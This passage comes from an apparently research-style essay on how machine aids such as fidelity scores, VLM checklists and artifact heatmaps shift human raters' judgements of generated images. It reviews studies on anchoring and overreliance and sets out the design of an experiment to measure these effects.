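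In the study of CD changers, telling students the usual range of distortion was enough to change this. Few students knew whether a distortion of 0.01% was bad, and those who saw only one machine offered more if it was the one that held 20 discs than if it was the one with better sound. When Hsee told other students that most machines ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, they offered more for the machine with better sound, whether they saw one machine or both.

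A fidelity score of 0.62 beside a single image is like the distortion figure without its range. The rater can tell at once whether the picture is attractive, but she doesn't know whether most images score 0.5 or 0.9. The score might then barely change her priorities, although it could still act as an anchor. She can easily compare two images with scores of 0.62 and 0.88, and even a lone score would be meaningful if she were told that most images score between 0.5 and 0.9. A cross beside "three plastic cows" on a checklist is clear on its own. If Hsee's account applies, checklists should shift priorities for both single images and pairs, while bare scores should do so mainly for pairs.

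This does not contradict Chang and colleagues, who also found the effect when people saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it. In the hotel experiment with two options, they told participants the range of prices and ratings. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* also supports the prediction about pairs. It reports that numerical information predicted preferences better when people judged treatments together than one after another.

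Crosses on a checklist may lower an image's rating disproportionately when people judge it alone. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than one with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, although the larger set included the same 24. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. An image that earns 31 ticks and three crosses on a long prompt might similarly look worse than one that earns 24 ticks and no crosses on a shorter prompt.

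### Asking about each quality separately

The simplest protection is to have raters judge each quality separately. For Google's *Imagen 3* (2024), a report on an image generator, raters judged overall preference, prompt fidelity, visual appeal, fidelity to detailed descriptions and the number of objects in separate studies. The stated reason was to keep raters from conflating these qualities. Otherwise, raters may mark down the prompt fidelity of a picture they dislike, or excuse a missing object because the picture is beautiful.

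The questions also separated fidelity from visual appeal. For fidelity, raters saw two images with the prompt and chose the one that better captured its intent. They were told to ignore defects, and to ignore style unless the prompt mentioned it. For visual appeal, they saw the images without the prompt, so they couldn't reward an image for following it, and answered "Which image is more appealing to you?"

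Raters ranked Midjourney v6 first for visual appeal and Imagen 3 first for prompt fidelity, so they were distinguishing the two qualities at least partly. But Google did not test a version with all the questions on one form, which would have shown how much asking them separately kept raters from conflating the qualities.

If raters judge appeal without seeing the aid or the prompt, a fidelity score cannot influence that judgement. The developer can then combine the appeal and fidelity ratings with a fixed weight w, rather than leaving w to the rater. Raters may still copy the score when they rate fidelity, but this affects only the fidelity rating, which researchers can check against known errors.

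Asking about aesthetics and prompt fidelity in separate questions on the same form gives aesthetic ratings less protection if the score stays in view. The translators in the earlier study by Zouhar and colleagues gave lower overall scores when they saw highlighted errors, and a rater who has just seen three failed checklist items may likewise find the picture less attractive. An open question about overall preference gives no protection. Google deliberately let raters decide which qualities mattered most, and many datasets for training reward models contain only overall preference judgements.

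Another possible remedy is to show an aesthetic score next to the fidelity score. In the promotion experiment, people's choices did not differ significantly when both attributes were shown as numbers (27.9%) and when neither was (32.7%). But the aesthetic score would give raters a second anchor, and a less trustworthy one than the fidelity score, judging by how weakly GPT-4o's aesthetic ratings correlated with people's.

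### How likely a shift is, and when to want one

None of the experiments described here measured whether an aid changes how raters of generated images weigh aesthetics against prompt fidelity. The raters in the studies by Parthasarathy and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues worked without machine judgements, and the experiments on numbers used hotels, charities and job candidates. The case for a shift toward prompt fidelity is therefore an inference from other kinds of choice.

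The case for a shift in attention from aesthetics to prompt fidelity is strongest when raters make an overall comparison of two images and see a fidelity score beside each and no other number. This setup is the closest match to the experiments by Chang and colleagues, where the effect held when the topic, format and payment changed. A shift of several points seems more likely than not in such comparisons, though the rater's own view of the picture could make it smaller. The evidence suggests a weaker effect when raters see a single image with an unexplained score. When they judge appeal without seeing the prompt or the aid, there is no obvious way for a shift to occur.

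A shift of attention towards prompt fidelity can also be an improvement. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines that bias as weighting an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate, when other criteria would seem more relevant on reflection. Unaided image raters may favour looks in this way, because they can judge looks at a glance but need patience to check a long prompt. When Google tried prompts that averaged 136 words, pilot studies showed that comparing images with all the details was too demanding for raters. Google instead had raters compare the generated images with the photograph that each prompt described.

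Raters sometimes lack the knowledge to judge fidelity. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked yes/no questions about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time. With three automatically retrieved reference pictures beside the image, that fell to 2.5%, and agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.57. The pictures gave annotators no verdict to copy. A rater who can't tell whether a building is the right one can't take that into account in her overall preference, so giving her the means to tell will increase fidelity's influence on her choices even if her priorities stay the same.

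Whether raters gave fidelity too little weight before seeing the aid depends on what the images are for. Someone who needs a diagram with four labelled parts will want accuracy first, but someone choosing a phone background may not mind if a cup mentioned in the prompt is missing. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments on joint and separate evaluation leave open whether either is reliable, so a preference that appears only when scores make comparison easy is not necessarily the truer one.

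A developer who wants fidelity to count for more can say so in the instructions or set its weight when combining separate ratings. With a weight of 0.6, image A beats image B by 0.70 to 0.68, and anyone who disagrees with the weight can see it and propose another. If a score on the rating screen makes fidelity count for more instead, nobody chooses the size of the change, which will vary with the rater's comfort with numbers, the format of the score, and whether images appear singly or in pairs.

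## Judging the image before seeing the aid

In a judgement-first workflow, the rater records her rating of the image before seeing the aid, then decides whether to change it. The aid can't influence her first rating. It also shouldn't distract her from errors it didn't flag, because she finishes searching before she sees it. However, the aid may be less useful in this workflow if people tend to stick with their first answer.

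### Radiologists who saw the AI before or after answering

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing radiologists an AI's output from the start with showing it after they had given their own answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight answered first, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise their answers. The majority verdict of 10 to 13 other radiologists counted as correct.

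| | AI shown at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

(The clearer findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.)

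Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who always answered "absent" would have scored 93%. The effect of the triangles shows anchoring more clearly. Radiologists who saw the AI at once reported 48% of the findings that scored just above the 60% threshold and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 points. In the answer-first group, the gap was 15 points. That group recorded nearly all its answers before the triangles appeared, so about 15 of the 28 points probably reflect real differences between the findings, and the triangles account for roughly the other 13.

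Answering first seems to have reduced the harm from wrong AI output, but the 4-point difference in the last row is smaller than its standard error. Most of the difference came from false flags, which radiologists accepted 41% of the time when they saw the AI's output at once and 36% when they answered first. They overlooked 27% of the findings the AI had missed when they saw its output at once, and 25% when they answered first. There were too few radiologists to show whether answering first keeps people looking for errors that the AI doesn't flag.

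The answer-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that the AI contradicted. The workflow therefore removed most of the AI's influence, both good and bad. The radiologists in this group called the AI useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. They also rated it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2, although both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

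Whether radiologists answered before seeing the AI's output mattered more for minor findings than for critical ones. They reported 76% of the flagged minor findings when they saw the output from the start and 65% when they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Image raters may behave more as the radiologists did with minor findings, because little depends on a single rating of a generated image.

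### Interfaces that force people to think

Answering before seeing the aid is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions on 199 crowd workers. From a photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it, each from a list of about ten. Some worked without AI help, and some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

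The AI was right on three quarters of the meals. On the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. An artifact heatmap makes a similar error when it colours a harmless patch and leaves the real fault unmarked. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

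| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | about 72% | 8% |
| Forcing interfaces | about 67% | 27% |

Buçinca and colleagues count every acceptance of a wrong suggestion as overreliance, which the forcing interfaces lowered from 64% to 48%. Measured against people without the AI, overreliance fell from 41 points to 22. This is a large improvement, but when the suggestion was wrong, people still did much worse than they would have alone. Total accuracy hardly changed (56% and 57%), because the forcing interfaces also made people slightly less likely to benefit from correct suggestions. The three interfaces did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a delay.

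Participants rated the forcing interfaces as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They rated them slightly but not significantly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system again. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A rating team that chose its interface by asking raters which they preferred could easily pick the one that misleads them most.

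The benefit also depended on the person. Among participants who said they enjoy demanding mental work, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the drop from 50% to 37% was not significant. The first group also trusted the forcing interfaces less than the simple ones, while the second group trusted both about equally.

### Whether the first answer becomes an anchor

The AI in the veterinary study was more accurate than the radiologists, yet they almost never changed an answer because of it. This supports the objection that judging first only replaces the aid with the rater's own first answer as the anchor, and that people who have committed to an answer will reject good advice.

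People reject a lot of good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes and hotel reviews. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. In every 100 cases, only the AI was right in about 21 and only the person was right in about 13. People therefore ended up right in about 17 or 18 of these 34 disputed cases, while always accepting the AI's answer would have made them right in 21.

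But recording a first answer may not cause this resistance. Berger and colleagues found it in all ten datasets, including four in which people saw the AI's advice without first answering on their own. For those four, the researchers inferred how often people changed their minds by comparing them with a separate unaided group, so the estimates are rough. Still, anyone who looks at an image forms an opinion, even if they don't record it.

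People also hold to some first answers more firmly than others. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people rated their confidence on a five-point scale before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence multiplied their odds of switching by 0.58, so going from 2 to 4 would cut the odds to about a third. Image raters disagree with each other so often that many of their first answers are probably tentative, and they may revise more readily than the radiologists did.

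Yes/no questions can also hide a change of mind. A rater might think there is a 30% chance that an odd fold in a sleeve is an artifact, then move to 45% after seeing an aid that puts it at 60%. She would still answer "no". Numerical ratings reveal the change, and researchers can calculate the aid's weight by dividing the distance she moved by the distance between her first rating and the aid's, which here gives 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.51 for experts who made numerical estimates from pathology images. The AI influenced them more when they were under time pressure.

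The best test of the objection is to compare final answers between people who answered first and people who saw the aid from the start. Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier experiments of this kind with lay people. One found a marginal gain in accuracy from answering first, and the other detected no effect of the order on anchoring or accuracy. On the clearer findings in their own study, answering first lowered accuracy by 2 points where the AI was right and raised it by 4 where the AI was wrong. At those rates, answering first raises total accuracy only if the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. The forcing interfaces lowered accuracy by about 5 points where the AI was right and raised it by 19 where it was wrong, so they raise total accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time.

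The objection is partly correct, because good advice has less influence when it arrives second, but the measured loss is small. People can still benefit substantially from advice that arrives second. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) describes a deepfake experiment in which people were right 66% of the time alone and 73% after seeing a model's estimate and updating their answers, although the model alone was right only 65% of the time.

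### Counting helpful and harmful revisions

A team that stores the answers a rater gives before and after seeing the aid can see how the aid affected each judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes when the first answer and the advice differ: the person may change or keep a wrong answer, or change or keep a right one. When the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid. The invented counts below are for two raters who each answer 1,000 yes/no questions about images.

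| First answer | Aid | Questions | Rater A changed | Rater B changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 60 | 42 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| Right | Right | 680 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Raters A and B both started at 76% accuracy and finished at 80%, so they look equally good if only their final answers are compared. But A made 60 helpful revisions and 20 harmful ones, while B made 42 helpful revisions and 2 harmful ones. A changed a quarter of her correct first answers that conflicted with the aid. Because her first answers were recorded, the team can recover those 20. The team can also see that B ignored most of the aid's good advice and might benefit from a better explanation of the aid.

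*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports real counts of this kind. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, then saw an AI's verdict, its confidence and a heatmap. Of their revisions, 184 were helpful and 59 harmful, according to the labels in the public collection the X-rays came from. If every revision moved towards the AI's verdict, the students followed about 27% of the correct advice that contradicted them and gave up about 14% of their own correct answers.

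The balance of helpful to harmful revisions looked much worse under a different answer key. Three radiology specialists and trainees regraded the 50 X-rays and placed 23 in a borderline grade. By their grades, 61 revisions on the other 27 were helpful and 40 were harmful. By the public labels, the AI had seemed most useful on the borderline images, where 116 revisions were helpful and 26 were harmful. The AI had learned from labels in the same collection, so its advice may have shifted students' answers towards that collection's conventions. The new grades are not necessarily better, because the three readers often disagreed. A rating team has the same problem if its answer key comes from people who saw the aid, because revisions towards the aid will then tend to look helpful.

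Raters would revise some of their judgments without any aid, because they look at the image twice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) points out this problem in an experiment where radiologists received AI help only on a second review of the same cases. Asking raters to look again at some images without the aid would show how many revisions to expect from the second look alone.

### Keeping the first answer independent

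People may put less effort into a first answer if they know help is coming. In one of the mammogram experiments, participants searched less of each image when they expected marks to follow. But the Hungarian students' first answers were right 60.4% of the time both when the AI was about to appear and in a separate session without it. They had to tick the signs of arthritis they could see before answering, which may have kept them attentive. Raters who earn a few cents per image have more reason to enter anything and let the aid correct it, so a team should check the quality of first answers separately.

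Raters can also see the aid's result before they open an image. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in German breast screening had a case list that showed, before they opened an examination, whether the AI had called it normal. A queue of generated images sorted by fidelity score would give raters the same kind of hint.

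If an aid appears late, raters may move on before seeing it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested recommendations that appeared at the end of recorded medical scenarios. In 103 of 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. A rating form can prevent this by locking the next image until the aid has been shown. To save time, it could do this only when the aid disagrees with the rater. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an image-labelling job that worked this way, in which workers whose first choice matched the AI's went straight to the next image. But raters who made the same error as the aid would move on without rechecking it.

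Berger and colleagues propose never showing the aid to raters. One person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. In simulations with the ten datasets, this was 4.45 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw its advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. If the first person made the same mistake as the AI, no tie-breaker was called, and tie-breakers chose the AI's wrong answer more than half of the time. The procedure may suit a team that wants a correct label on most images, but a team looking for the artifacts its aid misses would do better to keep every unaided answer and examine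 the disagreements itself.

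## How to test an aid on raters of generated images

No published experiment seems to have compared the errors raters find in generated images when they are shown VLM answers, fidelity scores or artifact heatmaps with the errors raters find unaided. The closest experiment measured only how long the work took. A direct test is feasible because researchers can plant errors in images with editing models, and studies of other tasks have already tried most of the steps.

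### The closest existing comparison

*X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a generator of multi-camera driving videos that a team led by Boyang Wang built for training and testing self-driving systems. Annotators mark where and when each fault appears in a video. To speed this up, the team trained a VLM to mark suspected faults first, which annotators then accept, correct or reject. The same five annotators took two days to mark 150 videos from scratch and one day when they started from the VLM's marks.

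The team doesn't report how many faults were found each way, or which way came first. Halving the time is a large saving compared with the 10% or so per passage that translators saved in the study by Zouhar and colleagues. The annotators may simply have drawn fewer boxes, or they may have searched less where the VLM had marked nothing.

*X-World 1.6* reports some figures that indicate what such a VLM leaves for people to find. On a set of 420 camera views, the VLM detected 71.7% of the faulty ones, and 73.0% of the views it flagged were faulty. The faulty views it detected carried 86.0% of the penalty points that human annotators had assigned. The faults it missed were mostly less serious, since the other 28.3% of faulty views carried only 14.0% of the points, or about two fifths as many per view as the ones it detected.

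The team also adds the corrected annotations to the VLM's training set. If annotators overlook a fault that the VLM didn't flag, the VLM trains on an example with the fault unmarked and may become less likely to flag it.

Raters of still images already use machine aids too. In *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the objects that each image should contain, and raters marked the missing or distorted ones. Raters also picked out faulty regions from a set that software had outlined, and scored the image on prompt relevance, aesthetics, coherence and artifacts. The list contains no verdict on the image, but raters could easily overlook an object that Gemini had left off it. *ImagenWorld* used the lists to explain the scores and did not test how they affect raters.

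### A reference set of known errors

Testing an aid requires images whose errors people have already identified without using it. *EditRefiner* (2026) describes a good procedure for labeling errors in edited images. Annotators had to pass a qualification test, three of them marked each image independently, and an expert team reviewed the results. The annotators marked artifacts separately from places where the edit had not followed the instruction.

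In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had different annotators mark each image in three successive rounds to make the marks more complete. Three other people then rated their confidence in a sample of the marks as 0, 0.5 or 1, and found most of them sound. However, if later annotators see the earlier marks, they are working with an aid. Having annotators mark the images independently before the confidence check avoids this.

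Independent marks can also be used to estimate how many errors nobody found. If two raters each find 70 errors and 49 of these are the same, the estimated total is 70 × 70 / 49 = 100. The two raters found 91 between them, so they missed an estimated 9. This estimate is probably too low, because both raters are likely to overlook the same difficult errors. If each careful rater has a 30% chance of finding an error, three independent raters would all miss it 34% of the time and five would all miss it 17% of the time, so five raters are much better than three for subtle faults.

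Planted errors remove this uncertainty because the researcher knows where they are. Zhang and colleagues made 119 pairs of images that differed in one body region. Software selected the region, an image model repainted it several times, and annotators kept versions with a single clear artifact. The unedited image in each pair can be used to measure how often raters report the planted error when it isn't there. Zhang and colleagues point out that this image may still contain other faults, so careful raters should check it too. A test of overreliance would also need to keep versions with subtler artifacts, since almost nobody misses a clear one.

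Repainting one region can leave traces elsewhere in the image. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) asked 153 people whether photographs were real or edited. They recognised 63.8% of the ordinary edited images, but only 56.2% of those whose pixels outside the edited region came from the original photograph. Researchers should therefore paste the repainted region back into the original image, so that raters can find the error only in that region.

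### Assigning raters and images

Researchers should randomly assign each rater to one of four groups: no aid, VLM answers, a score or a heatmap. Shi and colleagues could not treat their comparisons as causal because they had no record of random assignment. Raters should stay in one group throughout, since habits learned with an aid may persist after the aid is removed.

Each of the three aids needs its own group of raters because people may respond to them differently. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical images, when the advice was wrong, people were about 6 points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong advice less often when the AI gave a separate opinion for each type of input instead of one overall opinion. A checklist also splits its advice into parts, so it might mislead raters more than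 a single score.

All three aids should cover the same errors. Otherwise the heatmap and the score might differ in their effects because one covers hands and the other covers the number of cups. A fidelity score doesn't reflect a sixth finger that the prompt never mentioned, so a test on artifacts should use a plausibility score, which the model trained by Liang and colleagues also predicts. Fidelity scores are better tested separately, by having raters choose between pairs of images.

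The following batch would give each rater 50 planted errors, of which the aid flags 30.

| Type of image | Images per rater | What the heatmap shows |
|---|---|---|
| One error, flagged | 20 | A patch on the error |
| One error, unflagged | 10 | Nothing |
| Two errors, one flagged | 10 | A patch on one error |
| No planted error, false flag | 10 | A patch on a sound area |
| No planted error, no flag | 20 | Nothing |

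Three quarters of the 40 flags are right, close to the precision of the VLM in *X-World 1.6*. The images with two errors test whether a correct flag on a hand makes raters stop looking before they notice a faulty ear, which the mammography experiments could not show. False flags should fall on places where other images have real errors, so that raters can't dismiss a flag because of its position. No rater should see both the faulty and the clean version of an image.

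The four groups must see the same share of faulty images, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. In the batch above, 40 of the 70 images (57%) have an error. A team whose generator rarely makes mistakes should repeat the test with a lower share, because the results at 57% may understate the harm.

Raters in every group should mark the errors they see, say whether the image has any artifact, and rate its aesthetics and prompt fidelity. Comparing aesthetic ratings is a simple way to check whether the aid has an unwanted influence. If the same clean image gets a lower aesthetic rating when the aid falsely flags it, the flag has affected how attractive raters find it, or at least how attractive they say it is.

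Two more groups would be worth adding if the budget allows. One would answer the checklist questions without seeing the VLM's answers, as Hu and colleagues' raters did, to separate the effect of the checklist from that of the answers. The other would mark errors before seeing the aid. When Kunar tested this order with mammograms, people missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks appeared from the start, without raising more false alarms. She also found that people seldom used the marks when they had to ask for them, so a test should display the aid automatically.

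### Why to withhold flags at random

The errors that an aid naturally misses also tend to be harder for people to find. In the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers who were not shown the software's marks did much worse on the cancers that the software had missed. Comparing how aided raters do on flagged and unflagged errors would therefore mix the effect of the missing flag with the difficulty of the error.

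Comparing aided and unaided raters on the same unflagged errors avoids that problem, but it can make the aid look safer than it is. If unaided raters find only 15% of the natural misses, detection can fall by at most 15 points. The effect of a missing flag may also depend on the kind of error. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports functional faults, such as an object that could not work as shown, in 58.7% of the images studied and anatomical faults in 51.4%. Viewers mentioned functional faults less often than their frequency would suggest, and anatomical faults more often. A test of an aid that misses mostly functional faults therefore can't show how a missing flag affects the search for anatomical faults such as extra fingers.

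Researchers can test an aid by randomly removing its flags from some of the errors it catches. A program chooses which flags to remove separately for each rater, so the same malformed hand is flagged for some raters and not for others. Any difference in detection beyond chance must then come from the flag. The unaided group rates the same images, and its detection rate is the baseline for measuring overreliance.

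How to remove a flag depends on the aid. On a heatmap, the program deletes the patch. For a score, it shows the score of the clean twin, as if the model had not detected the error. In a list of answers, it can either change "No, the left hand is malformed" to "Yes, the hands look normal" or delete the question. Changing the answer gives raters an explicit all-clear, which made people miss more cancers in some of the mammogram experiments, so the team should choose the option that matches the aid it intends to use.

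Withholding flags at random makes the test less realistic. Some of the withheld flags will be for obvious errors, and missing those may lower raters' trust in the aid, as it did for a while with the translators. The test may then find less overreliance than the aid would cause in normal use, where the errors it misses are less obvious. A separate analysis of errors the aid missed on its own would show the effect in normal use, while the withheld flags show the effect of the missing flag itself.

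### How many raters the test needs

Suppose that unaided raters find 70% of the unflagged errors and that the test should detect a fall to 60%. With an 80% chance of detecting it and a two-sided significance level of 5%, the number of independent judgements per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.6, this gives about 353. One judgement here is one rater's chance to find one unflagged error.

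Judgements by the same rater are not independent, because some raters are more careful than others. If each rater judges m unflagged errors and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is ρ, the number of judgements needed must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 errors per rater and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 690 judgements, or 35 raters.

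| Unflagged errors per rater | Judgements per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 510 | 52 |
| 20 | about 690 | 35 |
| 40 | about 1,040 | 27 |

Longer batches bring diminishing returns. Even with an unlimited number of errors per rater, the test would need 18 raters per group.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and it implies that raters' individual detection rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the standard deviation is 18 points, the correlation is 0.15 and each group needs 68 raters instead of 35. A small pilot should measure the standard deviation first, since professional translators differed greatly in how many false marks they accepted.

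Comparing three aids with the unaided group also raises the risk of a false positive, because it involves three tests instead of one. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this but raises the requirement to 46 raters per group, or 184 across the four groups. Detecting a fall of 5 points instead of 10 would take 134 raters per group even without that correction. The study should also plant many varied errors, because a hundred raters who all judge the same three errors reveal little about other errors.

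Small tests can easily miss real harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.20, which is compatible with anything from a fall to about 32% to a rise to about 44%. A team that treats such a result as proof of safety could adopt an aid that reduces raters' corrections by a fifth.

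Researchers should count errors the aid flagged separately from those it didn't. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found more faults in texts when they could see a model's critiques, but most of the faults they reported came directly from the model. Agreement between raters also can't replace a check against known errors. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that chatbot raters who saw an anchor gave ratings closer to it and were generally more consistent, whether or not the anchor was a good guide.

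### Poorer detection or greater reluctance

Aided raters who report fewer unflagged errors may be worse at telling faulty images from sound ones, or only more reluctant to report. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, which are reports of an error in an image that has none. It uses two measures:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ · [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

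"Hits" is the share of real errors that raters report, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means raters are better able to tell real errors from non-errors, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to report errors. The cases below are invented.

| Raters | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
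| Aided, more reluctant to report | 55% | 10% | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Aided, skip half of the unflagged images | 35% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the share of errors that raters report falls by 15 points, but they discriminate as well as before. In the third row, raters examine half of the images as carefully as the unaided group does and answer "no artifact" to the rest without looking, so both percentages halve and d′ falls sharply.

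Results from Alberdi and colleagues' mammogram study show that both changes can occur together. On cases the software did not mark, unaided readers recalled 46% of the women with cancer and 12% of the healthy women, for a d′ of 1.07 and a c of 0.64. Readers who used the software recalled 21% and 6%, for a d′ of 0.75 and a c of 1.18, so they were more reluctant to recall anyone and also discriminated less well. The d′ and c values are only approximate because they come from group averages and the groups differed in ability.

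People also become more reluctant to report targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examined this shift in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Since feedback may affect the shift, all four groups should receive the same feedback or none.

A test with 35 raters per group can distinguish the two aided cases in the table, but not cases that are much closer together. With the batch described earlier, the 95% confidence interval for a difference in d′ would be about ±0.3. Eye tracking on a small laboratory group could show whether raters looked at the errors they failed to report. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) used this method on people comparing pairs of generated images, with one pair for each of 150 prompts.

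### Estimating a shift towards prompt fidelity

To find out whether an aid makes raters give more weight to prompt fidelity, researchers can have every group choose between pairs of images. For each image, they need a fidelity score F and an aesthetic score A, both from 0 to 1. A model then predicts the choice from the differences within the pair:

P(raters prefer image 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_F · ΔF + β_A · ΔA))

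ΔF is the fidelity of image 1 minus that of image 2, and ΔA is the same for aesthetics. The coefficients β_F and β_A show how strongly each difference affects the choice. Researchers estimate them separately for each group and compare the ratio β_F / β_A.

The ratio matters because careless choices shrink both coefficients. In the pair from the earlier weighting example, image A is 0.3 better on fidelity and 0.4 worse on aesthetics.

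| Raters | β_F | β_A | Ratio | Choose image A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Aided, give fidelity more weight | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 55% |
| Aided, choose more carelessly | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 44% |

The careless raters choose the more faithful image more often than the unaided raters do, but only because their choices are closer to random. A team that looked only at the percentages would wrongly conclude that the raters' priorities had changed.

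The scores F and A must come from separate raters who never saw the aid. The aid may change how the test raters judge fidelity and aesthetics, and a machine's fidelity score contains the errors the test is meant to study. The separate raters should judge aesthetics without seeing the prompt, as Google's raters did. Random error in their scores will shrink the coefficients, but it should affect all groups about equally because every group chooses between the same pairs.

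The pairs must include many in which one image is more faithful and the other more attractive. If the more faithful image were nearly always the more attractive one, the model could not estimate the two coefficients separately. Other features can also affect the choice. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that people rated images with more attractive faces as better even when those images were equally or less faithful. Researchers can add facial attractiveness to the model as a third difference, or leave out pairs with prominent faces.

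A higher ratio doesn't show why fidelity counts for more, since raters may be copying the displayed score. To measure copying, a program can raise or lower some displayed scores by 0.2 at random, and the model can include a term β_S · ΔS, where ΔS is the difference between the scores shown. β_S measures how much raters follow the displayed score, and β_F measures how much they respond to fidelity as unaided raters saw it. If β_S is large and the ratio of β_F to β_A is the same as in the unaided group, raters are mostly copying. If the ratio rises, they may be giving fidelity more weight or noticing more of the errors, and their separate fidelity ratings can help distinguish the two.

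The random adjustments also measure anchoring in those fidelity ratings. If raising the displayed score by 0.2 raises raters' own fidelity ratings by 0.08 on the same scale, the anchor has a weight of 40%.

This part of the test needs about as many raters as the search for errors. If unaided raters choose the more faithful image in half of the pairs where fidelity and aesthetics conflict, detecting a rise to 60% takes about 385 independent choices per group. With 20 such pairs per rater and the same correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises to 750 choices, or 38 raters, per group. Estimating a change in the ratio will usually take more choices, because both coefficients are uncertain and the ratio becomes unstable if aesthetics has little effect on the choices.
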